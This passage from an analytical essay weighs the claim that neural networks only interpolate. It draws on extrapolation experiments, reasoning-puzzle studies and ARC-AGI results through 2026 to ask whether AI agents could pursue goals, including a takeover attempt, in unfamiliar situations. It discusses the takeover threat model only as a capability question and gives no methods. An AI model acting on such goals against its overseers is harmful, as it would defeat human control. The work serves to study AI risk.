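In a fourth sense, an input counts as interpolation if the training distribution has appreciable density there, meaning that very similar inputs would come up reasonably often in training. This can differ sharply from being in the convex hull. If half the training inputs are near 0 and the other half are near 10, then 5 is in the hull, but the density there is almost zero.

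A stricter-sounding version uses the support of the distribution, roughly the region where its density is above zero. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) concludes from the universal approximation theorem that a network "knows nothing outside the support of the data". The theorem does not imply this, because it does not constrain what the network does outside the region the theorem covers. Support is also a poor test for language models, because the web contains so much strange text that hardly any input falls outside it.

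Density is closer to what most practitioners have in mind. It fits well with the i.i.d. guarantees and with the large drop in accuracy that D'Amour and colleagues found on pixelated images. But it is hard to say how much density is enough. Suppose an email has 200 words and the writer had 20 plausible choices for each. Any particular email then has a probability of about 10^−260. A language model can still answer it, so a low probability for the exact input cannot be what makes networks fail.

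Comparing densities doesn't solve this. Suppose each of an image's 784 coordinates independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest where every coordinate is 0, but typical samples are about 28 units (the square root of 784) from that point, so the distribution practically never produces its highest-density input. Encoding the same inputs differently, for instance by using the logarithm of brightness instead of brightness itself, can also change which inputs have higher density.

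To avoid these problems, a defender could ask how often inputs of the same kind occur in training. That may well be the right question, but answering it requires describing the relevant kinds. A plan to defraud a bank in 2027 is new as a whole document but ordinary as a fraud, or as a series of emails and payments. Whether such inputs are rare enough in training to stop the network depends on which description matches the way the network represents the plan.

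### Recombining what training provided

In the loosest sense, a network interpolates if it handles a new case using features or procedures it learned in training, even if it combines them in a new way. Chollet describes a language model as a database of millions of small programs, with the prompt acting as an address. When a user asks how to sort a list in Python and wants the answer in a pirate's voice, the model retrieves the knowledge about sorting and applies a program for changing style. It can do this even if the training text contains no explanations of Python in a pirate's voice.

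Recombination can extend far beyond recorded cases. A system with 1,000 procedures can arrange them into 10^15 sequences of five. Training data containing a billion of those sequences would cover one in a million. The theorem described earlier, on familiar steps in unfamiliar tasks, shows that reliable steps can make a new sequence reliable, at least while the steps already written are correct.

Chollet thinks human intelligence also works by recombination, so it would be misleading to call this *mere* interpolation. According to what he calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis, the world's apparent novelty comes from a fairly small number of basic patterns in endless arrangements, and intelligence consists of extracting those patterns and recombining them on the fly. He adds that nobody, however intelligent, could react to a future that had nothing in common with the past.

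He complains that classic deep-learning models cannot do this. They learn abstractions in training, he writes, but have "zero ability to recombine what they know at test time". This is hard to reconcile with the pirate example, where the model joins two programs. He may mean that these models can apply two memorized programs in a row but can't assemble a long new procedure out of many parts. In that case the limit is a matter of degree, and anyone making the objection needs to specify how many parts a network can combine and how many a dangerous plan would need.

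A network limited to recombination could still pursue goals in new situations, because most plans are new arrangements of familiar actions. Someone moving a business to another country has to find premises, hire people and open bank accounts, and may have done all of these before in some form.

### The dilemma for the objection

The senses of interpolation that are easiest to establish therefore rule out very little. It's true that many networks fit all their training examples and that networks build their answers from things they have learned, but neither fact prevents goal pursuit. Restriction to local generalization might well prevent it, but whether large current models have that restriction is exactly what people disagree about. (The convex hull is an exception to this pattern. It is easy to measure, and the measurements show that networks work outside it.)

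This does not refute the objection. Local generalization is a coherent idea with some evidence behind it, and it might describe large models as well as small ones. But a defender of the objection has to argue for that separately. The step from "a network is a curve fitted to data" to "a network is helpless in new situations" seems compelling mainly because the word "interpolation" is used for both.

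The first premise is easiest to defend if familiarity means closeness in the network's own representation, but this sense also makes the second premise harder to defend. The defender needs a reason to think that the network represents a whole takeover attempt as far from its training even when it represents each step as routine.

### A version that could be tested

The defender's best answer is to propose a distance that people can measure before they know how a network performs. Bonnasse-Gahot's measure could be a starting point. For a language-model agent, researchers could record its internal activities on a large sample of its training episodes, record them again at the start of each new task, and measure the distance to the nearest match. They would then predict, for example, that the agent will succeed less than 10% of the time on tasks beyond a certain distance. If it often succeeded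 on those tasks, the prediction would be wrong. If it failed as predicted across many kinds of tasks, the first premise would have much stronger support than it has now.

Outside researchers may be unable to use this measure because they often lack access to a developer's training data, and a distance that works for recognizing digits may be uninformative for a task with hundreds of steps. Researchers would also have to rule out other explanations for failure, such as complexity. Chollet claims that a language model's ability to solve a problem depends entirely on familiarity and not on complexity. Zhang and Zhou's lower bound, which depends on the depth of a search, suggests that some failures may come from complexity instead. To separate the two, researchers would have to test familiar tasks that need a lot of computation and unfamiliar ones that need very little.

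They would also have to choose the change in advance. A contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* argues that research on distribution shift should start by specifying which shifts it covers, because people who have already looked at the test data can tailor an algorithm to it. Similarly, someone who has already seen which tasks the network got wrong can tailor the definition of "unfamiliar" to fit them.

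The claim that neural networks only interpolate becomes unfalsifiable if solving a problem counts as evidence that the problem was within the training data. Chollet writes that language models fail on "any sufficiently novel problem, no matter how simple". Without an independent measure of novelty, a defender can always say that a problem the model solved wasn't novel enough. His account of patching could create a similar problem. He says that more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing models' failures and supplying better answers, and that this is how models came to pass particular trick questions. That explanation is reasonable where someone can show that the relevant examples were added, but if it were used to explain every improvement, no result could count against the claim.

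Chollet's 2017 post made a more testable prediction. He wrote that no amount of data would enable a deep-learning model to write programs or make long-term plans. For example, he said that even with hundreds of thousands or millions of product descriptions and the matching source code, nobody could train a model to read a description and produce the software. Language models now routinely write working programs from such descriptions. A defender of the prediction can't appeal to the amount of code in their training data, because Chollet had said that more data would not help.

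## How networks behave outside their training data

Unlike a failed forecast about programming, controlled experiments can show what a network does with truly unfamiliar input, because the experimenter chooses the training data and knows exactly what it leaves out.

### Straight lines and default answers

As explained in the discussion of learning theory, the predictions of a network of rectified linear units eventually follow a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. They trained networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range, along directions leading away from the origin. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions. The researchers also proved how quickly the predictions straighten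 for infinitely wide two-layer networks.

Suppose a network learns y = x² from inputs between −1 and 1, then continues past 1 in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, which is 2. At x = 3 it predicts 5 instead of 9, and at x = 10 it predicts 19 instead of 100. Xu and colleagues' networks also failed on cosines and square roots. They did well on linear functions, but only if the training data extended in every direction. The errors were much larger when one input coordinate stayed constant throughout training.

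The right design can make up for some of this. Graph networks, which process nodes and the links between them, predicted well on graphs of unfamiliar sizes when their architecture or input already included the nonlinear part of the task.

Linear continuation would be a serious problem for an agent that depends on a quantity far outside its training range, such as the controller of a robot moving at ten times its usual speed. It matters less for language models because their input is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An unfamiliar situation therefore usually reaches the network as a new arrangement of familiar tokens.

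Kang, Setlur and colleagues studied images and other inputs with many dimensions in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). They found that outputs instead drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was usually close to the best single answer the network could give without using its input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, that answer is a 10% probability for each class.

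The drift appeared across eight datasets and three loss functions, in image classifiers and in a small language model, DistilBERT. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. According to Kang and colleagues, the drift occurs because unfamiliar inputs produce activity that lines up poorly with the weights, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the biases increasingly determine the output.

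This is probably the best proposed mechanism for the first premise. A network that falls back on a constant output has stopped responding to its circumstances, and pursuing a goal requires responding to them. Developers could also use this effect. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always guessing the same label earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. A network that drifts towards that policy becomes cautious.

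But the effect has exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet specify exactly when it occurs. They also studied models that make a single prediction about each input, not agents that act over many steps and can look for more information or return to a familiar situation.

### Transformers trained on a few patterns

Much of the flexibility of language models comes from in-context learning, in which a network learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested how far this ability extends beyond the training data. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on about a billion sequences. Each sequence listed inputs and one function's values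 at those inputs, and the network had to predict the next value.

When the training data mixed two families of functions, the network identified the family from the prompt and predicted nearly as well as a network trained on that family alone. This held for straight lines and for waves. But its predictions became erratic when the prompt came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave in which both contributed substantially.

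Waves of unusual frequency gave a similar result. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of the billion sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network handled moderately rare frequencies but failed on the extremely rare ones.

The failure on sums counts against the view that transformers recombine what they have learned easily, since this network could handle both functions separately. But its training data never added two functions together, while web text constantly combines topics, styles and procedures. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on how much the pretraining data cover than on any general ability to extrapolate. They did not test a language model. They tried to repeat the work with tokens instead of continuous numbers, but the network barely learned its training task.

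Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, make a similar case about chain of thought, the intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer. They made up a task that uses strings of letters and two operations. Shifting moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Rotating moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In the main experiments, each problem gives a string and two operations to apply in turn, and the model has to write the intermediate string and then the final one.

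Zhao and colleagues trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch. The models made no mistakes on pairs of operations they had seen in training. When the training data included every pair except rotating twice, the models got the intermediate step right every time on that pair, but got the final answer right only 0.01% of the time.

When models trained only on shifting and then rotating had to rotate first, they shifted first instead, apparently reproducing the sequence they knew. They got every intermediate step wrong, but every final answer was right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

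These failures are striking, but the training data had very little variety. Two operations form only four ordered pairs, and a network can fit three of them without learning what an operation is in general. In a further round of training, the models quickly learned to handle the missing kind of example when it made up only about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues fairly call this a patch, but an agent that kept learning after deployment might collect that many examples from its first few failures.

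They also fine-tuned two larger language models, LLaMA3-8B (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3-14B (14 billion). Both scored 100% on familiar pairs. On a new pair, LLaMA scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%, and both scored zero on problems with just one operation.

However, the prompts represented the operations with invented symbols, and both models had answered at random before fine-tuning. They learned the symbols only from narrow training in which operations always appeared in pairs. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the models could have performed the operations if somebody had explained them in English. Zhao and colleagues did not test frontier models.

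### Apple's puzzles and the dispute over them

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave four kinds of puzzle to leading reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

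Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to nearly zero with more. As they approached that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people have to share a boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, but Apple's team counted those cases as failures. On the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution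 for 15 disks, and they nearly always produced a correct one, though he ran too few trials for a firm conclusion.

Shojaee and colleagues responded by dropping the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks. They also noted that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, well before the models ran out of space. Lawsen's corrected arithmetic supports this point, since it implies that the output limit should allow 12 or 13 disks.

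Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. But the same model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

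In the Hanoi results, Claude's error rate per move seems to rise with the size of the puzzle, so a steady rate of slips doesn't fully explain the results either. A 2.5% chance of error on each move would put the first mistake around move 40 on average, but it would also spoil more than half of all five-disk attempts, and Claude solved nearly all of those.

It's unclear how much of this is due to unfamiliarity. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and a larger tower differs from the usual examples mainly in needing more moves. The comparison between puzzles is better evidence for the first premise. Claude failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of that puzzle may be scarcer on the web. They could not check this because they did not know what was in Claude's training data.

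They also ruled out tools because they wanted to measure reasoning. An agent with a goal has no reason to accept that restriction and could write and run the program Lawsen asked for. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gives some evidence that tools help smaller networks. Networks that read their input one step at a time and had an external memory solved logic problems with 1,000 connected parts after training on smaller ones, though they generalized much less well on the Tower of Hanoi.

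*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Apple's approach to nine puzzles and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It attributes collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to errors that compound until the model can no longer track the disks. Such errors limit long computations and could stop an agent even in a familiar situation.

### Grokking and facts nobody stated

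In other experiments, networks learned much more than the answers they were trained on. Power and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of the table for an arithmetic operation and tested them on the missing entries. In one case, the network fitted its training examples within about a thousand steps but needed close to a million to do equally well on the missing entries. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking.

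Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how one such network did addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network represented numbers as angles on a circle and added them by combining rotations, which handles the wrapping automatically. It had moved from memorized answers to an algorithm that worked across the whole addition table.

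This is good evidence that networks can do more than look up stored answers or average the nearest ones, but it is weak evidence against the first premise, because the missing entries were a random sample from the same table. The standard i.i.d. guarantees concern this kind of test, and every number in it had already appeared in training. A harder test would leave out a systematic part of the table, such as every sum that combines two particular groups of numbers. If the network still got those right, a defender of the premise could no longer explain its success by saying that the test cases were a random sample of similar ones.

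Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models could learn facts that were implicit in their training data but never stated. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. The models could then say that the unknown city was Paris and answer further questions about it, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. In other tasks, the models learned which way a coin was biased after training on individual tosses, or wrote down a function after training only on its inputs and outputs. The ability was unreliable, especially in GPT-3.5 and with more complicated facts.

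On the interpolation reading, fine-tuning only moved the code number close to "Paris" in the model's internal representation. Pretraining had already supplied the geography and everything else the model knew about the city. To test this, researchers could take the distances from an invented map that matches no place in the pretraining text, then ask for routes or directions that no training example gave. Success would show that the model had built new structure from scattered facts instead of finding a familiar label for them.

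An agent, though, may only need to connect an unfamiliar situation to a familiar one. For example, someone who recognizes Paris on an unlabelled map can use everything they know about the city.

### Mathematical discovery

Open mathematical problems seem like an ideal test, since the training data can't contain an answer that nobody has found. *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes an early example, FunSearch. A language model proposed changes to a program, a separate evaluator scored the results, and the best programs went back into the prompt for the next round.

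One problem given to FunSearch was to find as many points as possible in a grid with three positions along each axis, without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. Anyone can check the set by computer, by going through its 130,816 pairs of points and confirming that the third point on each pair's line is never in the set.

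The check shows that the answer is correct, and the earlier record shows that it was new, but neither shows where the novelty came from. The model might have supplied ordinary variations on existing code while the evaluator picked out the rare one that worked. This explanation doesn't apply when a model writes a complete proof without such a search. A defender of the interpolation view could still reply that every technique in the proof had already appeared in the literature. Proof-checking software doesn't settle that question, since it only establishes that each step follows from earlier ones.

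A more decisive experiment would train a model only on mathematics published before an important technique was invented and see whether the model invented it too. If it did, familiar text would be a much less plausible explanation for its success. If it only produced proofs that recombined older techniques, the interpolation view could still be true, but only in the loose sense that counts recombination as interpolation, which doesn't rule out pursuing goals.

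### Experiments with known training data

Some studies from 2026 avoid much of the guesswork by controlling what the model learns from. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that a transformer trained by reinforcement learning on chains needing at most four reasoning steps could then solve chains of up to 11. Zhao and colleagues' models, trained on chains of a single fixed length, could not get from two steps to three. This transformer was trained on chains of one to four steps and rewarded for correct final answers, and either difference could have helped. The paper's theory also requires the training data to include enough simple problems.

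Results also differ between models. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), GPT-2, a language model from 2019, solved 21 to 25% of puzzles like those in its training data and none outside that range. Another setup solved 84% of puzzles at sizes eight and nine and 75% at size ten, though all three sizes were outside its training data.

When GPT-2 failed on familiar puzzles, it mostly repeated loops of legal moves without getting closer to the solution. On unfamiliar puzzles, more than 91% of its failures were illegal moves. This is capability misgeneralization, as the objection predicts, but the other setup shows that the prediction doesn't hold for every network.

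More varied training data often helps networks handle problems unlike those they were trained on. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) trained transformers to write programs and measured how far each test problem was from the training set. Testing the objection requires an independent measure of distance like this one. Training on programs that varied more in both form and meaning raised the share of distant problems the model solved on its first attempt from about 10% to about 19%, though most first attempts still failed.

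*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found a sharper effect in a test that reversed the roles in a rule to which particular tokens had been tied during training. A model that had learned only which token usually went where would get the reversed cases wrong. When the tie had been perfect in training, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models with a larger vocabulary still followed the rule.

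These results count against the first premise as a general law about networks, because similar networks can fail or succeed outside their training data depending on how varied the data were. But the experiments with small models don't show how far a frontier model's skills extend.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) comes somewhat closer to that scale with OLMo3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Its researchers knew which parts of the original pretraining data had pushed the model towards matching surface patterns and which towards generalizing. In a small preliminary experiment, they continued training a partly trained copy on text selected to encourage one behaviour or the other. On one test, the selected text kept the model to the intended behaviour, while randomly chosen text left it switching between the two.

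## Benchmarks built from unfamiliar tasks, and how proponents responded

Outsiders rarely know what is in a frontier model's training data, so researchers who want to test one on unfamiliar material usually write new tasks and keep them secret. Chollet's ARC benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, is the best-known attempt. Since Chollet is the most forceful advocate of the first premise, the benchmark shows what kind of success he thought interpolation could not produce. Models have since come close to the maximum score on all three versions.

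### A grid task

Each task in the first version, which Chollet published in 2019, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. In this much smaller example, 0 is an empty cell and the other digits are colours:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
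0 2 0    0 0 0     4 0 0    0 0 0     8 6 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0 -> 0 0 0     4 0 1 -> 4 0 0     0 0 0 -> ? ? ?
0 0 5    0 2 5     0 0 0    4 0 1     0 3 0    ? ? ?
```

One rule that fits both examples is that coloured cells fall until they reach the bottom or land on another coloured cell. Shifting the whole picture down one row would explain the second example but not the first, where the 2 drops two rows and the 5 stays put. In the test grid, the 8 falls to the bottom left corner and the 6 lands on the 3. The answer, row by row, is 0 0 0, then 0 6 0, then 8 3 0.

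Solving an ARC puzzle takes only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill, and he thought most benchmarks measured how many skills it had already stored. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he called language models a "big interpolative memory" and said that each ARC puzzle would probably be new even to someone who had memorized the entire internet.

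He also disputed the suggestion that models fail because they struggle to read grids, and attributed the failures entirely to the tasks being unfamiliar. He said that a language model fine-tuned on some of the tasks can solve small variations of them, so it can evidently parse the input and represent the solution.

### What the later versions added

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but often requires the test-taker to apply several rules in sequence or infer what symbols mean. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the benchmark, reports in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

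The third version, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but does not explain the controls, the rules or what counts as winning. The player has to try actions to learn what they do, guess which state ends the level and plan a way to reach it. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

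ARC Prize's designers also tried to measure novelty. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test compares the games with each other, but not with a model's training data. The designers also deliberately made the private games, which determine official scores, different from the 25 public ones.

### The scores

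| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (preview) | 87.5% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | about 3% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | over 90% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
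| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

For comparison, the winner of a 2020 competition on the first version scored about 20% with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The two o3 rows are for different models because OpenAI changed o3 between the preview and the public release.

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a model takes to finish each level. ARC Prize divides a human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squares the result, so if the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human number, and unfinished levels score zero. Later levels count for more. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, even though it won every game. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the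 games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, and many individuals failed at some games.

The early models mostly failed outright. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and found that models often correctly identified what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. This is roughly what the first premise predicts. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* relays ARC Prize's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, almost always identified the core mechanics and lost later, when it had to combine them into a long plan. It was also the first frontier model ARC Prize had verified as solving one of the games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play.

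No higher score seems to have appeared since. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave the September figures on 28 October. The launch comparison for Claude Fable 5.2, printed in November in Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*, omits ARC-AGI-3, probably because scores had so little room left to rise. According to Alberto's *GPT-6 Astra*, the benchmark's next version is due in early 2027.

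### The harness dispute and the human comparison

A harness is the software that passes a model its inputs, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes, but discards its hidden reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that they fit in the model's input.

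OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed histories.

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) objects that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%. She also points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, well above its best result with the Standard harness.

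She is right that the harness has to stay the same when comparing models. But the objection about goal pursuit concerns what a system can do in an unfamiliar setting with the equipment it would normally have. Developers have good reason to give agents a working memory, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would play badly too. So the higher score seems more relevant to that objection, as long as the harness does not contain hints about the games.

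Some harnesses do contain them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the same model scored 0% with or without it. Hand-written strategies had helped only where they happened to fit. Preserving a model's reasoning is a general-purpose change, and it brought Astra close to the maximum across the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses to test frontier models. (It reserves another 55 for its competition.)

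ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* puts the average reduction at 51.7% per level. A system that tried moves at random until something worked would need far more actions than a person. But only moves in the game count as actions, and there is no limit on how long a model can reason between them. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. Astra therefore learned each game from little experience, but it may have used a great deal of computation to do so.

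### Training on similar tasks

Chollet anticipated that a model could do well without the ability he wanted to measure. He told Patel that "with enough scale, you can always cheat," because somebody could generate hundreds of millions of ARC-like puzzles and train on them until they overlapped with the secret test.

ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes, so the model's training data almost certainly included ARC data.

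The high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are therefore weak evidence against the first premise. A defender of the premise can say that training covered so many grid puzzles that each secret puzzle closely resembled some of them. This explanation is less plausible for ARC-AGI-3, which has few public games to copy and private games with largely different mechanics. It is still possible, because a developer could commission thousands of small games with unexplained rules, and ARC Prize cannot inspect OpenAI's training data to check whether OpenAI did so.

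Suppose OpenAI did that. Astra would then have practised working out unknown games, but it would still have had to discover the rules of each private game while playing it. The practice would have made it familiar with exploring a strange environment and learning how it works. A defender could call this interpolation between games, but an agent would need the same skill to pursue a goal somewhere new. It would be unclear whether practice on small games improves exploration elsewhere. A developer could investigate this by training two otherwise identical models, one with such games and one without, and testing both on unfamiliar software or laboratory equipment.

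### How Chollet narrowed his claim

When Patel asked in June 2024 whether the largest language model might reach 80% on ARC within a year, Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical". The preview of o3 scored 87.5% six months later. Chollet had also said he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the fly to a task that was "truly novel from the perspective of its training data".

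Chollet responded quickly to o3, calling its result "a genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities", as *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. He suggested that o3 searches at test time for a chain of thought that solves the task, where each chain is in effect a program written in ordinary language. He acknowledged that this was a guess, since OpenAI had not published how o3 worked. On this account, o3 could assemble a new program, while earlier models could only fetch a stored one.

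Chollet had already complained in the June interview that most language models do "static inference", meaning that they do not adapt to the task at hand, so it would be unfair to treat this explanation as an excuse he invented afterwards. He praised a system by Jack Cole that fine-tuned a small model separately on every test problem. Patel put its score at 35%, and Chollet said that without this step it would get only 1 or 2%. When Patel suggested that such adaptation would be easy to add to large models, Chollet replied that it was "the important part". They disagreed partly about how hard it would be to add, and Patel's side turned out to be closer to the truth on that question.

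The 2026 paper explicitly makes the narrower claim that base language models, meaning those that do not adapt at test time, are limited to "memorization and interpolative retrieval" and still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Reasoning models can adapt to tasks further from their training distribution, but according to the paper they succeed only in domains where they have enough background knowledge and where their answers can be checked exactly. The paper says human reasoning does not depend on domain knowledge in the same way.

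Astra's score of 96.7% with no reasoning effort seems to count against the first limit, although Astra could still adapt through its written replies and the record of earlier moves, and its training may have included a lot of reasoning. The second limit is hard to apply to games designed to need almost no background knowledge, so a defender would have to say that Astra had acquired the relevant knowledge from similar games. The games do meet the other condition, since completing a level shows the player that it did something right.

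Chollet had committed himself to taking fast progress seriously. In spring 2026, when the best models were still below 1%, Semafor reported his view that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress towards AGI. After the Astra launch, online commenters quoted him as saying that he had expected models to saturate the benchmark in about a year, depending on how directly developers targeted it, and that this had happened about twice as fast. (The description of Astra as a "step change", which some writers credit to him, comes from a statement by ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt.)

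Chollet now restricts the first premise to models without test-time reasoning and holds a weaker version for the rest. This is a reasonable response to the evidence, but the restricted premise is of little use to the objection, because the systems that worry people are agents that reason before they act. Anyone citing Chollet in support of the objection would need his June 2024 claim about language models, which he no longer makes about current reasoning models.

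### Marcus and Millière

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for decades that neural networks generalize badly. He favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine a network with explicit rules and symbols. Unlike Chollet, he included reasoning models in his criticism. In a 2025 essay that he quotes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he wrote that language models "with and without inference time 'reasoning'" were not a direct route to the kind of AGI that could transform society for the good. In spring 2026 he still saw weaknesses in their planning, reasoning and generalization.

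He cites an experiment that supports this well, in which researchers at Tufts University compared robot-control models based on language models with a hybrid that used a symbolic program for planning. On a three-block Tower of Hanoi, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best of the other models. On a four-block version that none of them had trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others never finished.

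In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product "explicitly creates and manipulate[s] symbolic world models". He had claimed vindication before, in the July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. He described the 2026 post as very tentative. He wrote that nobody knew how robust Astra's ability was, called this "THE key question", and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

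Marcus has long said that good reasoning needs an explicit model of the world, and Astra's notes fit that claim well. He has also said that engineers should build hybrids of networks and symbolic components, because networks are poor at this on their own. Astra supports that second claim if OpenAI built in a separate symbolic component, but counts against it if the network learned to write symbolic notes without one. Marcus himself complains that OpenAI has revealed little about how the system works, so his claim of vindication was premature on this point.

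Marcus has redefined which systems the first premise covers rather than giving it up. Once a network that writes down rules counts as symbolic, its success is no longer evidence against the view that networks generalize badly. Taken far enough, this would make the view impossible to refute, since every network that generalized well could be reclassified. But Marcus has also fixed some tests in advance, which protects him from this charge. At the end of 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would accomplish ten specific tasks. When Astra came out, Marcus believed no system had yet done any of them. Three days later, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, he thought Astra might do one or two.

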